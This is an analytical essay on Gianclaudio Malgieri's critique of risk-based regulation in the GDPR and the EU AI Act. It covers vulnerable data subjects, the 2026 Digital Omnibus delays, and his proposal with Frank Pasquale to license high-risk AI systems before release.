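# Gianclaudio Malgieri's critique of the risk-based approach in AI regulation

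## Risk and rights in the GDPR and the AI Act

Gianclaudio Malgieri is a legal scholar who works on data protection, human vulnerability and the regulation of artificial intelligence. Leiden University's staff page, *Gianclaudio Malgieri*, lists him as Associate Professor of Law & Technology and a board member at eLaw, the university's centre for law and digital technologies. Much of his work deals with how European Union law uses the idea of risk. Under a risk-based approach, legislators set duties according to how likely and how severe the possible harm is. Malgieri would keep this kind of regulation but wants legislators to tie it to the fundamental rights in the EU Charter, such as privacy, data protection and non-discrimination.

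No single text sets out Malgieri's critique. Most of it comes from three works. The book *Vulnerability and Data Protection Law* (2023) is about people who are more exposed than others to harm from data processing. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024), written with the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale, argues that developers should have to justify high-risk AI systems before releasing them. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (2025), written with Cristiana Santos, who teaches law at Utrecht University, says in a footnote that the risk-based nature of the GDPR and the AI Act is outside its scope. This is a reason to be careful about crediting Malgieri with a general theory of risk regulation.

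### How the GDPR uses risk

The first of those laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers nearly all processing of personal data by companies and public bodies. The law calls whoever decides why and how to process the data a controller. The same principles bind every controller, whether it is a village sports club with a membership spreadsheet or an advertising network. A controller must have a legal ground for processing the data, tell people what it is doing, collect no more than it needs and keep the data no longer than necessary.

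Risk then mostly determines how much the controller has to do. Article 24 requires measures that fit the risk, and Articles 25 and 32 extend this requirement to the design of products and services and to security. Under Article 35, a controller planning processing that is likely to be high-risk must first carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written study of the dangers and ways to reduce them. The sports club can probably manage with a password and a short privacy notice, but a hospital that shares patient records cannot. Some duties, including the DPIA, apply only above a certain level of risk, but the principles apply at every level.

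The GDPR refers to risks "to the rights and freedoms of natural persons", and lawyers disagree about what that means. Recital 75, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, combines likelihood with severity and refers to processing that could lead to "physical, material or non-material damage". Malgieri and Santos find the link to damage too narrow, because damage is a private-law concept for losses to property, health or other values. They also report two wider readings. Raphaël Gellert, who has written a book on risk in data protection, takes a "risk to a right" to be the risk that a controller will fail to comply with the GDPR's principles. The Article 29 Working Party, the former body of European data protection authorities, wanted assessors to consider every adverse effect, even a general loss of social trust. A data protection impact assessment is close to a legal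 compliance check on Gellert's reading, rather than the forecast of damage it would be on the narrower one.

### How the AI Act uses risk

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, gives risk a larger role than the GDPR does, because the risk class of a system or practice largely determines which duties exist.

Article 5 bans some practices outright. Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *AI Act timeline* gives as examples emotion recognition at work and in schools, manipulative techniques, and profiling to assess the risk that someone will commit a crime. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs a third-party check under the EU safety laws in Annex I, or it may have a use listed in Annex III, where the areas include employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The provider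 (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must manage the system's risks, document it and, before marketing it, put it through a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. Some deployers (the organisations that use the system) must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under Article 27. They are mainly public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

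Article 50 adds transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and other synthetic content, whether or not the system is high-risk. Most remaining software is not in a risk tier that carries specific duties. General-purpose models, the large models that other companies build on, have separate rules.

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the "probability of an occurrence of harm" combined with "the severity of that harm", but gives no formula for combining them. Article 3 doesn't define harm either, although recital 5 mentions physical, psychological, societal and economic harm. The definition plays a limited role in sorting systems into tiers, because legislators put uses such as recruitment on the Annex III list in advance, without requiring anyone to calculate a probability for each new tool. Article 6(3) allows some case-by-case judgement, since a provider may conclude that its Annex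 III system poses no significant risk of harm and so is not high-risk. The provider makes that assessment itself and must document it.

Malgieri and Santos count four expressions for much the same thing in the EU's digital laws: "risk" to rights in the GDPR, "risk of harm" and "impact on fundamental rights" in different parts of the AI Act, and "negative effects" on the exercise of rights in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A deployer who has to write both a DPIA and a FRIA could reasonably be unsure whether the two assessments address the same question.

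Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR almost untouched, so software in the Act's lowest risk tier must still comply with data protection law if it processes personal data. Showing that a practice is unregulated therefore requires checking the GDPR as well as the AI Act.

### The contrast between risk and rights

Under a rights-based approach, failing to respect a right or a legal duty is a violation even if nobody can show harm. Suppose a recruitment firm that ranks job applicants with software ignores one applicant's request for a copy of her data, which the GDPR entitles her to receive. She gets the job anyway and loses nothing. Under a rights-based approach, the firm has still broken the law and owes her an answer. A regulator with a purely risk-based approach would first ask how likely such a refusal is to hurt people, and how badly, and might well decide to prioritize other cases.

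Now suppose that the firm has not yet launched the software, and that it gives lower scores to people who have taken parental leave. No applicant has been harmed, so none has grounds for a complaint. An approach that applies only after a breach can do little at this stage, while a risk-based rule can require the firm to test and repair the software before anyone applies.

Malgieri and Santos describe the rights-based approach as a yes-or-no matter and the risk-based approach as a gradual one, concerned with forecasting bad events. They see merits and drawbacks in both. They choose the rights-based approach, but add some measurement tools from the risk-based approach.

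They also tend to equate "risk-based" with "harm-based", which the Working Party did not. Following them would be a mistake, because an objection to counting only damage does not apply to a risk assessment that also counts breaches of rights.

### The case for the risk-based approach

Defenders of the risk-based approach usually argue that it is proportionate. Under Recital 26 of the AI Act, rules should fit the intensity and scope of the risks. If the maker of a spam filter and the maker of a tool for screening asylum claims had identical duties, either the first would face too much paperwork or the second would face too few requirements. Excess paperwork burdens small companies most, since a compliance file costs them as much as it costs a large firm.

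Another advantage of the risk-based approach is predictability. A start-up can read Annex III of the AI Act before it writes any code and learn roughly what its obligations will be. Rights are harder to plan around, because it may be unclear whether a scoring tool discriminates unlawfully until a court rules, years after the tool went on sale.

Enforcement is probably the best argument for the risk-based approach. Authorities have few inspectors, and risk tiers direct them to the systems where mistakes do the most harm. A rights-based approach often depends on complaints, but a person turned down for a loan by software may never find out that software was involved, and she can't complain about a breach she doesn't know of.

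These arguments are good, but they don't justify a purely risk-based approach. Rights law has its own proportionality test. Legislators used this kind of reasoning in 2026 when they added two bans to the AI Act and justified them, in recital 14 of the amending regulation, as proportionate limits on freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. Calling a law "risk-based" also doesn't guarantee that it gets the balance right. Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, call the Act a medley of product safety law and fundamental rights protection, and warn that it may deliver too little of either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues by contrast that the Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems.

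### What applies in December 2026

Much of the Act is still waiting to take effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part on AI is now law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026 and in force since 27 July. Its main effect is to postpone the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the resulting dates:

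| Date of application | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50; start of enforcement for the rules that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the transition period for marking synthetic content |
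| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in Annex III, including the FRIA |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in products under Annex I |

In December 2026 the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models apply, as does a duty to support AI literacy among staff, which the Omnibus softened from a duty to ensure it. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so no deployer has to carry out a FRIA. Most of what Malgieri and others have written about the high-risk tier therefore concerns rules that no company has had to follow.

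The official reason for the delay is practical. Companies were to rely on technical standards from two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, but the European Commission acknowledged that these bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline. Many member states were also late in setting up their authorities. The European Parliament's press release on its June vote, *AI Act* (2026), presented the amendments as keeping the risk-based approach intact. That may be true, but postponing a deadline by sixteen months a few days before it falls weakens the argument from predictability.

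The delay may be permanent for some systems. Under the amended Article 111, the rules do not cover a high-risk system already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that a company first sells in November 2027 and never redesigns might never have to meet the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

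Other amendments affect the assessments themselves. A deployer may now complete parts of its FRIA by quoting or citing a DPIA, and the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, must produce a questionnaire to simplify the process. Reusing a DPIA saves duplicate work, but it also makes the difference between a "risk" to rights and an "impact" on them matter more, since deployers will be carrying text from one document to the other.

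The new bans show that risk-based reasoning extends even to the Act's prohibitions, which look like its most absolute rules. A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to produce sexual deepfakes. If the system can produce them but is not intended to, the ban applies only where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it.

The GDPR half of the Omnibus has moved more slowly. The member states agreed only their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and on 17 November *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the changes as planned. The campaign network EDRi (2026) argued that the Commission's proposals would move the GDPR from a preventive, rights-based framework towards self-assessment and managing risks after the fact. It criticised,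 among other things, wider exemptions from the DPIA.

Malgieri objected to the Digital Omnibus as soon as it came out. Leiden University's *The Digital Omnibus is a risk for our digital rights* (2025) reports his concern that whether data count as personal would depend on "what a controller claims to know". The member states have since agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

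His objection was about who gets to draw the boundary of the law, and the same question arises about who defines risk. Controllers write their own DPIAs, providers can decide under Article 6(3) that their own systems pose no significant risk, and legislators wrote Annex III. It is also unclear what counts as harm, since the applicant whose request the firm ignored may have lost nothing that a court could value in money. The categories may also miss harm to some people if, as Malgieri holds, vulnerability comes in layers that depend on a person's situation and relationships.

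## Vulnerable people and the GDPR's idea of risk

A controller assessing risk may easily picture a typical user. People who differ from that user may face much greater danger from the same processing, but the GDPR barely covers them. It mentions "vulnerable natural persons" only once, in recital 75, which lists processing their data, "in particular" that of children, among the circumstances that can make processing risky. In *Vulnerable data subjects*, Malgieri and Niklas (2020) infer from the words "in particular" that adults can be vulnerable too, and ask which adults the law should protect and from what. Malgieri developed this argument further in his 2023 book.

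### Who is vulnerable, and to what

Scholars disagree about who is vulnerable. Martha Fineman, an American legal theorist, treats vulnerability as part of being human. Ryan Calo applies a similar idea to privacy. He argues that information about people gives others power over them, so anyone can be vulnerable to a company that holds their data. Lawmakers more often name particular groups, such as children, asylum seekers or people with disabilities. Malgieri and Niklas object that treating everyone as equally vulnerable gives no extra protection to the people who most need it. They also object that naming groups can stigmatise their members, and that each new group adds rules to an already complicated regime.

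It is also unclear when vulnerability matters. It can matter during the processing, when a person can't follow a privacy notice, feels unable to refuse, or doesn't know how to use her rights. Malgieri and Niklas call this decisional vulnerability. It can also matter afterwards, when the processing leads to discrimination, manipulation, or physical or psychological harm. A person can have one problem without the other. For example, a lawyer from an ethnic minority may fully understand an insurer's privacy notice and still pay more because of a biased pricing model. Children often have both problems, and the GDPR gives both as reasons for protecting them, citing their limited awareness of risks in recital 38 and the damage they might suffer in recital 75. According to Malgieri and Niklas, a law based only on consent and procedure can miss real suffering, while one based only on harm could end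 up with an endless list of damages.

### Layers instead of labels

Their answer comes from the bioethicist Florencia Luna, who describes vulnerability as a set of layers. Everyone has some, but some people have more than others, and a person can gain or lose them as her status, location or relationships change. Some layers produce others. For example, a migrant who loses a residence permit may then lose a job and a home. Luna would assess each layer by how harmful and how likely its effects are, then try to remove it, or at least reduce it and avoid making it worse.

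This approach deals well with the disagreement about who is vulnerable, because it protects everyone to some degree without labelling any group. It does less to settle whether the law should look at the processing or its outcome. For that, Malgieri and Niklas rely on the DPIA, in which the controller must examine both whether the processing is necessary and proportionate and what risks it creates.

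Luna's two criteria closely resemble the "likelihood and severity" that controllers must consider under Article 24 of the GDPR. Malgieri and Niklas therefore call layered vulnerability compatible with the risk-based approach, and they expect that approach to help data protection law take account of discrimination and inequality. They want controllers to keep assessing risk, but for particular people in particular situations. The Article 29 Working Party had already warned that processing with "little impact on individuals generally" could significantly affect minorities or vulnerable adults. The European Court of Human Rights also gives harm more weight when it falls on a disadvantaged group, although Malgieri and Niklas note that the court had not used the idea of vulnerability in privacy cases.

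Defining vulnerable people simply as those at higher risk would be circular, because a controller couldn't then use their vulnerability to assess the risk. The book at least partly avoids this by identifying a cause of the higher risk. According to Winau's *Book review* (2024), its main hypothesis is that data subjects (the people whose data a controller processes) are vulnerable when an imbalance of power between them and the controller creates a higher risk to their fundamental rights. A controller can look for such an imbalance before it estimates any harm. For example, employees depend on their employer for wages, and patients depend on a hospital for treatment. The Working Party included both in its list of vulnerable data subjects. In a later paper on "scalable fairness", which Universiteit Leiden's *eLaw presents two papers on fairness and vulnerability in AI* (2025) summarises, Malgieri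 argues that fairness in digital regulation should be proportional to asymmetries of power.

### A constructed example

Suppose a mobile operator adds a map to its family plan that shows the account holder where every phone on the plan is. Half a million people use the map, mostly to find lost phones or see who will be late for dinner. If the operator considers only these common uses, it will conclude that the map is low-risk. But one user has just left a violent husband, who still holds the account, and the map shows him where she is sleeping. If one user in a thousand is in a position like hers, the operator has put 500 people in danger.

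She has several layers of vulnerability. Her husband is violent, he pays for her phone, and she is living at an address that has to stay secret. Some of this may change within a year. The book's definition probably covers her, because the operator decides who can see the map and she can't change the setting. It fits a little awkwardly, since the person she fears is not the controller.

Even if the operator argued that she agreed to the map when she joined the plan, Malgieri and Niklas would not accept consent from someone in a state of decisional vulnerability. The Working Party also considered consent invalid if inappropriate pressure kept the person from exercising free will. Some vulnerable people can still consent. The lawyer with the biased insurer can decide for herself, and Malgieri and Niklas recommend asking people in her position for consent before reusing their data for a new purpose.

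Without valid consent, the operator would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", another legal ground in the GDPR. It would then have to weigh those interests against the woman's. Malgieri and Niklas think a vulnerable person's rights can outweigh the operator's interests, in which case the processing should not start.

The operator should discover all this in its DPIA. The Working Party made the vulnerability of data subjects one of nine signs that processing is high-risk. Malgieri and Niklas want the controller to match each safeguard to a risk, for example by changing how it informs people who struggle with privacy notices or regularly auditing a system that might discriminate. Under Article 25, on data protection by design, the operator would have to build its safeguards into the product. It could let any adult on the plan hide her phone without notifying the account holder.

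Some risks have no adequate safeguard. Malgieri and Niklas give the example of research into people's sexual orientation in countries where homosexuality is a crime. If a risk assessment shows a high risk that the controller can't reduce by reasonable means, the controller must consult the data protection authority under Article 36, and the authority can ban the processing. The GDPR's principles of fairness and lawfulness can also rule out processing.

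### Gender and the average user

Much of the GDPR assumes a typical user who reads privacy notices, weighs the risks and then decides. In *The vulnerable data subject*, Malgieri and González Fuster (2022) argue that the law implicitly treated this user as a man, and women mainly as people who needed protection. The evidence for a male default is thin. It includes the male pronouns in the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, which they admit were common at the time, and a drawing in a 1998 European Commission handbook. But few people of any gender read privacy notices this way, and Winau considers Malgieri's criticism of the "average" data subject clearly justified.

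Malgieri and González Fuster also reject the idea that women are vulnerable simply because they are women. A 2016 Commission study of consumers found that women fared worse on several measures, such as comparing energy deals, but that men were slightly more likely to do nothing when they had a problem. Malgieri and González Fuster's example of a vulnerable person is a woman with insecure work for a food delivery platform, whose employer asks for her consent to access health data on her phone. A male courier might be in much the same position. The Spanish data protection authority also considers people's situations, and its list of high-risk processing includes data about victims of gender-related violence, such as the woman on the family plan.

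### Vulnerability in the AI Act

The AI Act mentions vulnerability much more often than the GDPR does. In a post on Oxford University Press's blog, *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Malgieri counts 16 mentions in the Act but no definition, and finds that the wording varies greatly.

Malgieri thinks most highly of Article 7(2)(h), which applies when the European Commission considers adding uses to the high-risk list. The Commission must take into account whether people are in a "vulnerable position in relation to the deployer" because of their status, knowledge or economic circumstances, among other things. The article ties vulnerability to a person's situation and treats an imbalance of power much as the book does. But it binds only the Commission, so companies don't have to apply it to the people their systems affect.

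The ban in Article 5(1)(b) is narrower. It covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Age and disability are close to group labels, but the last phrase could describe a person's circumstances. Malgieri points out that the list leaves out employees, gamblers, people addicted to social media, patients without disabilities and victims of gender-based violence, unless one reads "social situation" very broadly. He accepts that a ban needs a clear and foreseeable list, which would explain why this one is shorter than the list in Article 7, but he doesn't think "social or economic situation" is clear.

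According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's guidelines treat the list of vulnerabilities as exhaustive, so only age, disability and socio-economic situation count. The guidelines' examples include a toy that encourages children to complete increasingly risky challenges, and an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. Exploiting other weaknesses may still violate the separate ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a), which also requires significant harm.

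Others favor a broader reading. Galli and Novelli find some vulnerability in every interaction between a person and an AI system, and would use the phrase "specific social situation" to bring that vulnerability under the ban. This might protect gamblers, but it would make it hard to say whom the ban doesn't cover. *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement* treats litigation as a way to clarify the text, with gambling advertisements as an example.

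Two other provisions are among the postponed rules for high-risk systems. Under Article 9(9), providers must consider whether a system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, as appropriate, "other vulnerable groups", which is again a label. Article 27(1)(c) requires deployers to list the categories of people and groups that their use of the system is likely to affect "in the specific context". This wording leaves room for vulnerability that depends on the situation, but Article 27 as adopted in 2024 does not contain the word "vulnerable", and a deployer could list only "job applicants". Malgieri therefore overstates the requirement when he writes that deployers must analyse and mitigate vulnerabilities in a FRIA.

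Rebrean and Malgieri's *Vulnerability in the EU AI Act* (2025) tries to bring these scattered references together. According to Universiteit Leiden's summary, it proposes a layered interpretation that could guide the prohibitions, the high-risk requirements and enforcement. This interpretation would fit Article 27 fairly easily but would be harder to apply to Article 5(1)(b), where the Commission recognises only three sources of vulnerability.

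### Can a company know who is vulnerable?

Finding out which people are vulnerable can put them at risk, even though it may seem to be the only way a controller can protect them. The mobile operator could ask all its users whether they are afraid of someone on their plan, but the answers would be extremely sensitive, and a record of them could put people in danger. The GDPR also forbids controllers from collecting more data than they need.

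Darren Grayson Chng, a lawyer in Singapore, notes in SCL's *BOOK REVIEW* (2023) that Malgieri discusses controllers who are unaware of vulnerable data subjects in chapter 8 of the book. According to Winau, Malgieri's answer is that controllers should work out in which situations they are likely to process vulnerable people's data, and should not examine individuals to tailor protection to each one.

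This works for the woman on the family plan. The operator only needs to know that some people leave violent partners, and it can let every adult hide their phone without asking why. But Winau finds it unclear whether such safeguards should apply to everyone, and what a controller should do when different people need different ones. A man with dementia may be safer if he can't hide his phone. The operator can't choose the right setting for him and for the woman without knowing something about them.

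Audits are harder still, because a company generally needs some data on ethnicity to find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic minority. At a 2022 symposium in Brussels where Malgieri gave introductory remarks, participants discussed whether banning the processing of vulnerable people's data would protect them or deepen bias (Future of Privacy Forum, 2023).

If a duty depends on knowing that vulnerable people are among the users, companies also have a reason to stay ignorant. Malgieri and González Fuster describe a "Frosties effect". When Kellogg's UK faced limits on sugar in children's cereals, it announced that Frosties were not aimed at children. They argue that the GDPR's special rules on children's consent had a similar result. Companies declared that their services were not for children, and some then ignored the possibility that they held children's data. A duty to consider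 foreseeable situations is harder to avoid in this way.

### Is the test predictable enough to enforce?

Winau's most serious criticism is that the book leaves open how far different layers of vulnerability make a risk high, and how much a controller must do to make that risk acceptable. Two operators could assess the family map honestly and reach opposite conclusions. A post on the blog Transformative Private Law makes the broader criticism that, in debates on the digital economy, the term "vulnerability" often hints at harm but gives little guidance on how to interpret or enforce the law.

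Malgieri and Niklas recognise that their reading leaves a lot to the controller, and suggest codes of conduct, certification and guidance from data protection authorities. In the book, Malgieri also argues for a legal definition of vulnerability, with guidelines that regulators would keep up to date. Winau would have liked him to draft the definition. Scott Skinner-Thompson, who reviewed the book for Jotwell in 2025, is more enthusiastic and, like Malgieri, sees the DPIA as a good place to apply these ideas. But he adds that Malgieri recognises his own reading of the GDPR as "aggressive (albeit textually strong)".

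A contextual test can also take protection away. Malgieri and González Fuster describe a 15-year-old who asked a company for his data. The company demanded his birth certificate and a copy of his parents' identity card, and he complained. The data protection authority declined to decide whether the demand broke the law, because he clearly knew his rights and had never seemed to think he had to comply. Malgieri and González Fuster call this "contextual invalidation" of vulnerability and insist that everyone, including people who seem less vulnerable, must have strong protection to begin with.

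Whether authorities can enforce the test probably depends on what they ask of companies. An authority would find it hard to fine an operator for misjudging how many layers of vulnerability a customer has, but could much more easily act against one whose DPIA for a location map doesn't mention domestic violence, especially in Spain, where the authority's list names victims of domestic violence. A list of situations like this one shows companies what to look for without labelling a whole group, but it covers only the situations the authority has thought of.

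## The AI Act's risk tiers and the proposal to license AI systems

Most of the checks that the AI Act requires before a system goes on sale apply only to uses that legislators have listed as high-risk. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, call this a "timid" form of advance control. They propose requiring companies to prove that a high-risk system is lawful and obtain a licence before releasing it.

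Their article came out a month before legislators agreed on the final Act, so it criticises the European Commission's 2021 draft. The final Act partly addresses some of their complaints. They had earlier written about AI regulation in a July 2021 New York Times opinion article, "If You Don't Trust A.I. Yet, You're Not Wrong".

### Why check a system before release?

Much AI regulation applies ex post, after a system is in use or has harmed someone. Malgieri and Pasquale think this is often too late. Regulators have fewer resources than the companies they supervise, lawsuits take years, and a company can treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. They consider even the GDPR mostly ex post, because a controller generally doesn't need permission to start high-risk processing.

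They also argue that a late ban can hurt the people it should protect. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data. In March it issued a similar order against OpenAI over ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think both orders were justified, but write that many users suffered emotional distress because they had come to depend on the apps, so by then users would have been harmed whether or not the authority acted.

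The evidence for this distress is thin. Besides the orders, they cite two news articles, both about Replika. Only one describes distress, among users whose companions had stopped engaging in erotic role play. The company had changed the app for users outside Italy too, so it is hard to tell how much the Italian order contributed. Still, people probably depend more on an app the longer they use it, and a check before release would avoid that problem.

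### Which systems the Act checks

The draft required a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. Chatbots, deepfake generators, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (sorting people by their physical features) mostly had only transparency duties. Malgieri and Pasquale object that these systems can also be dangerous. They mention a suicide that a chatbot had encouraged and the risk of commercial and political manipulation.

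The final Act moved emotion recognition and biometric categorisation by sensitive characteristics up to the high-risk list in Annex III, which *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems under the AI Act* (Cabral, 2025) sets out in full. Chatbots and deepfakes generally stayed where they were, under what is now Article 50. The provider of a companion chatbot must make clear to users that it is a machine, but doesn't have to show before launch that it is safe for someone who is suicidal. Providers must also mark synthetic content in a machine-readable format, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. This may help people recognise deepfakes, but it doesn't stop anyone from making them.

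The Act's bans cover some of the remaining dangers, including harmful manipulation and, since December 2026, sexual deepfakes. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, a duty absent from the 2021 draft. But none of these rules requires a public authority to approve a chatbot before people use it.

### What the provider has to show

Malgieri and Pasquale call the draft's requirements for high-risk systems reasonable but incomplete. The draft covered data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. It did not mention fairness and had little on discrimination, imbalances of power or vulnerable people. A system could also pass its conformity assessment without proof that it complied with the GDPR.

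The final Act goes somewhat further. Article 10 requires providers to check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against those biases. If a system processes personal data, the provider's declaration of conformity must state that the system complies with data protection law. This is only the provider's own statement, but a false one would be hard to defend. Recital 27 lists fairness among non-binding ethical principles, but the Act still does not make it a separate requirement.

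The FRIA in Article 27 fills part of the gap by making some deployers consider who could be harmed. But it comes only after the provider has finished its own assessment, and a private employer that buys a recruitment tool usually doesn't have to carry one out.

### What affected people can see

A person who wants to challenge a decision needs to know why the company thought its system was lawful. Malgieri and Pasquale complain that under the draft's confidentiality rule the technical documentation "cannot be disclosed to the public". This slightly overstates the rule, now Article 78, which binds authorities and others who apply the Act but leaves providers free to publish their own documents. Providers have no duty to do so, however, and few are likely to volunteer.

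Article 49 also helps by requiring providers to enter most Annex III systems in an EU database, with their purpose, a short description of how they work and a copy of the declaration of conformity. Public bodies that use such a system must register too, and add a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment. Most of this is public, but entries on policing, migration and border control are not. Article 86 helps by giving people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

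Suppose the recruitment firm's software gives an applicant a low score because she took parental leave. Under Article 86 she could learn that the software affected her rejection, and perhaps that the gap in her employment counted against her, but she couldn't demand the firm's tests for discrimination. Malgieri and Pasquale would consider this an explanation without a justification, because it describes how the decision came about but doesn't show that the decision meets a standard outside the system, such as equality law. Malgieri and the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski had earlier proposed giving people meaningful information from an automated system's DPIA, which would bring her closer to a justification.

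### Most providers assess themselves

Malgieri and Pasquale describe the draft AI Act as a kind of "licensure", in which specialised bodies verify a system before its sale. Later in the article, they write that high-risk AI faces "neither a ban nor a justificatory requirement". Neither description is right for most systems in Annex III, because their providers must show that they meet the requirements but usually do so through self-assessment.

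Under Article 43, providers do their own conformity assessments in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, including employment, education and law enforcement. They check their own quality management and technical documentation, sign the declaration and put the CE mark on the system. In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider may assess itself if it has fully applied the official technical standards, and must otherwise go to an outside body. High-risk AI in products such as medical devices usually gets an outside check under existing product law. The 2021 draft divided the work in much the same way.

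A provider can't lawfully sell a high-risk system before this assessment, and authorities can later order it off the market. The Act resembles licensing in this respect, but there is usually no licensing authority. An Oxford Law Blogs post (2025) compares the Act to anti-money-laundering law, in which companies manage risks internally and supervisors inspect their files. Environmental impact assessment, by contrast, requires a public decision before a project goes ahead. The book chapter *The European Union’s AI Act* criticises the Act for leaving critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight. This strengthens Malgieri and Pasquale's case, since the Act is even less strict than they thought.

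### How the licence would work

*From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022) sets out an earlier version of the proposal. A developer would first assess the risk of its system and certify the result itself. If the risk is high, it would then have to ask a strict authority, such as a data protection agency, for approval. Until the authority approves the system, the law would presume it unlawful, and the developer would have the burden of proving otherwise.

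The 2023 article sets out what it would have to prove. Malgieri and Pasquale take their standards from Article 5 of the GDPR, which contains the principles that bind every controller. Applied to the recruitment firm, they would require roughly the following:

- Lawfulness: the firm has a legal ground for using the data and for any fully automated decision.
- Fairness: the software doesn't discriminate, manipulate applicants or exploit the firm's power over them.
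- Transparency: applicants receive meaningful information about how the software works and what it may mean for them.
- Purpose limitation: nobody collected the data, or built the algorithm, for some unrelated purpose.
- Data minimisation: the software uses only what it needs to find the best candidate, which excludes religion, sexual orientation and the likelihood of maternity leave.
- Accuracy: both the data and the resulting scores are correct, so the software has to predict job performance reasonably well.
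- Storage limitation: the scores don't depend on outdated information.
- Security: the system doesn't expose applicants to cyberattacks or other dangers.

The last principle, accountability, puts the burden of proof on the controller, which must be able to demonstrate that it complies (Article 5(2) of the GDPR). Malgieri and Pasquale infer that automated decisions are illegal by default until the controller justifies them. This goes further than the text, because a duty to be able to prove compliance doesn't imply a presumption of illegality. A taxpayer, for example, must be able to produce receipts, but the tax office doesn't presume that every return is false. The presumption would therefore probably need new legislation, which Malgieri and Pasquale propose for AI.

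The company would publish its justification, or at least a summary, so that people could use it in complaints and lawsuits. The authority would then grant or refuse the licence. Because a company could break its promises after getting a licence, the authority could require regular audits and renewals. Courts and regulators would keep their existing powers to act after a breach.

Malgieri and Pasquale illustrate this with a study of people who had searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease. Their mouse movements tended to show small tremors that only machine learning could detect. A health care provider could get a licence to use this inference for early diagnosis. A company that wanted to discriminate against people with Parkinson's would not get one, so it could not lawfully calculate the inference. Researchers could still publish the general finding.

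The example shows why they want to license particular uses instead of whole technologies. It is less clear how much the licence would add to existing law. Article 9 of the GDPR already prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent, and EU courts interpret health data broadly. But a company can now break that rule for years before anyone notices, while a licence would require it to disclose its purpose before processing the data. One reason for the audits is that the company could lie about its purpose.

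### Which systems would need a licence?

The article is inconsistent about which AI systems should need justification in advance. Malgieri and Pasquale complain that the draft Act requires checks only for high-risk systems, and they want justification to be "an ex ante requirement for all AI systems". But their conclusion proposes a presumption of unlawfulness only for high-risk systems. A footnote adopts the draft Act's definition of high-risk, so the proposal depends on the category they criticise.

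The 2022 version offers a way to reconcile the two positions. Every company could assess and justify its own system, and only those with high-risk systems would need a licence. But a company that wanted to avoid the licence would have an incentive to understate its risks in the self-assessment.

The draft's definition also leaves out Malgieri and Pasquale's best-known examples. Neither a companion chatbot such as Replika nor a general chatbot such as ChatGPT in ordinary use falls within any of the eight areas. If the licence covered only systems on the list, both could have gone on sale in Italy without one, and the authority would have faced the same choice between two harms. To prevent this, Malgieri and Pasquale would have to extend the licence to systems outside the list or add these chatbots to it.

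### Who decides what is high-risk?

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, finds no document that explains how legislators applied their criteria to choose the eight high-risk areas, and he considers the list a political compromise. The list can include harmless tools, such as software that finds duplicate records, unless the provider shows that an exemption applies. It can also miss health software that affects patients but doesn't legally count as a medical device.

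The Commission can change the list without a new law, but according to Cabral, Article 7 lets it add a use only in one of the eight existing areas, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of systems already listed. It can remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, as long as overall protection doesn't fall. A dangerous use outside those areas would have to wait for new legislation. Cabral notes that even a narrow amendment to the EU's Cybersecurity Act took more than a year and a half. Legislators can be faster when they want to. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months, although it mainly postponed duties.

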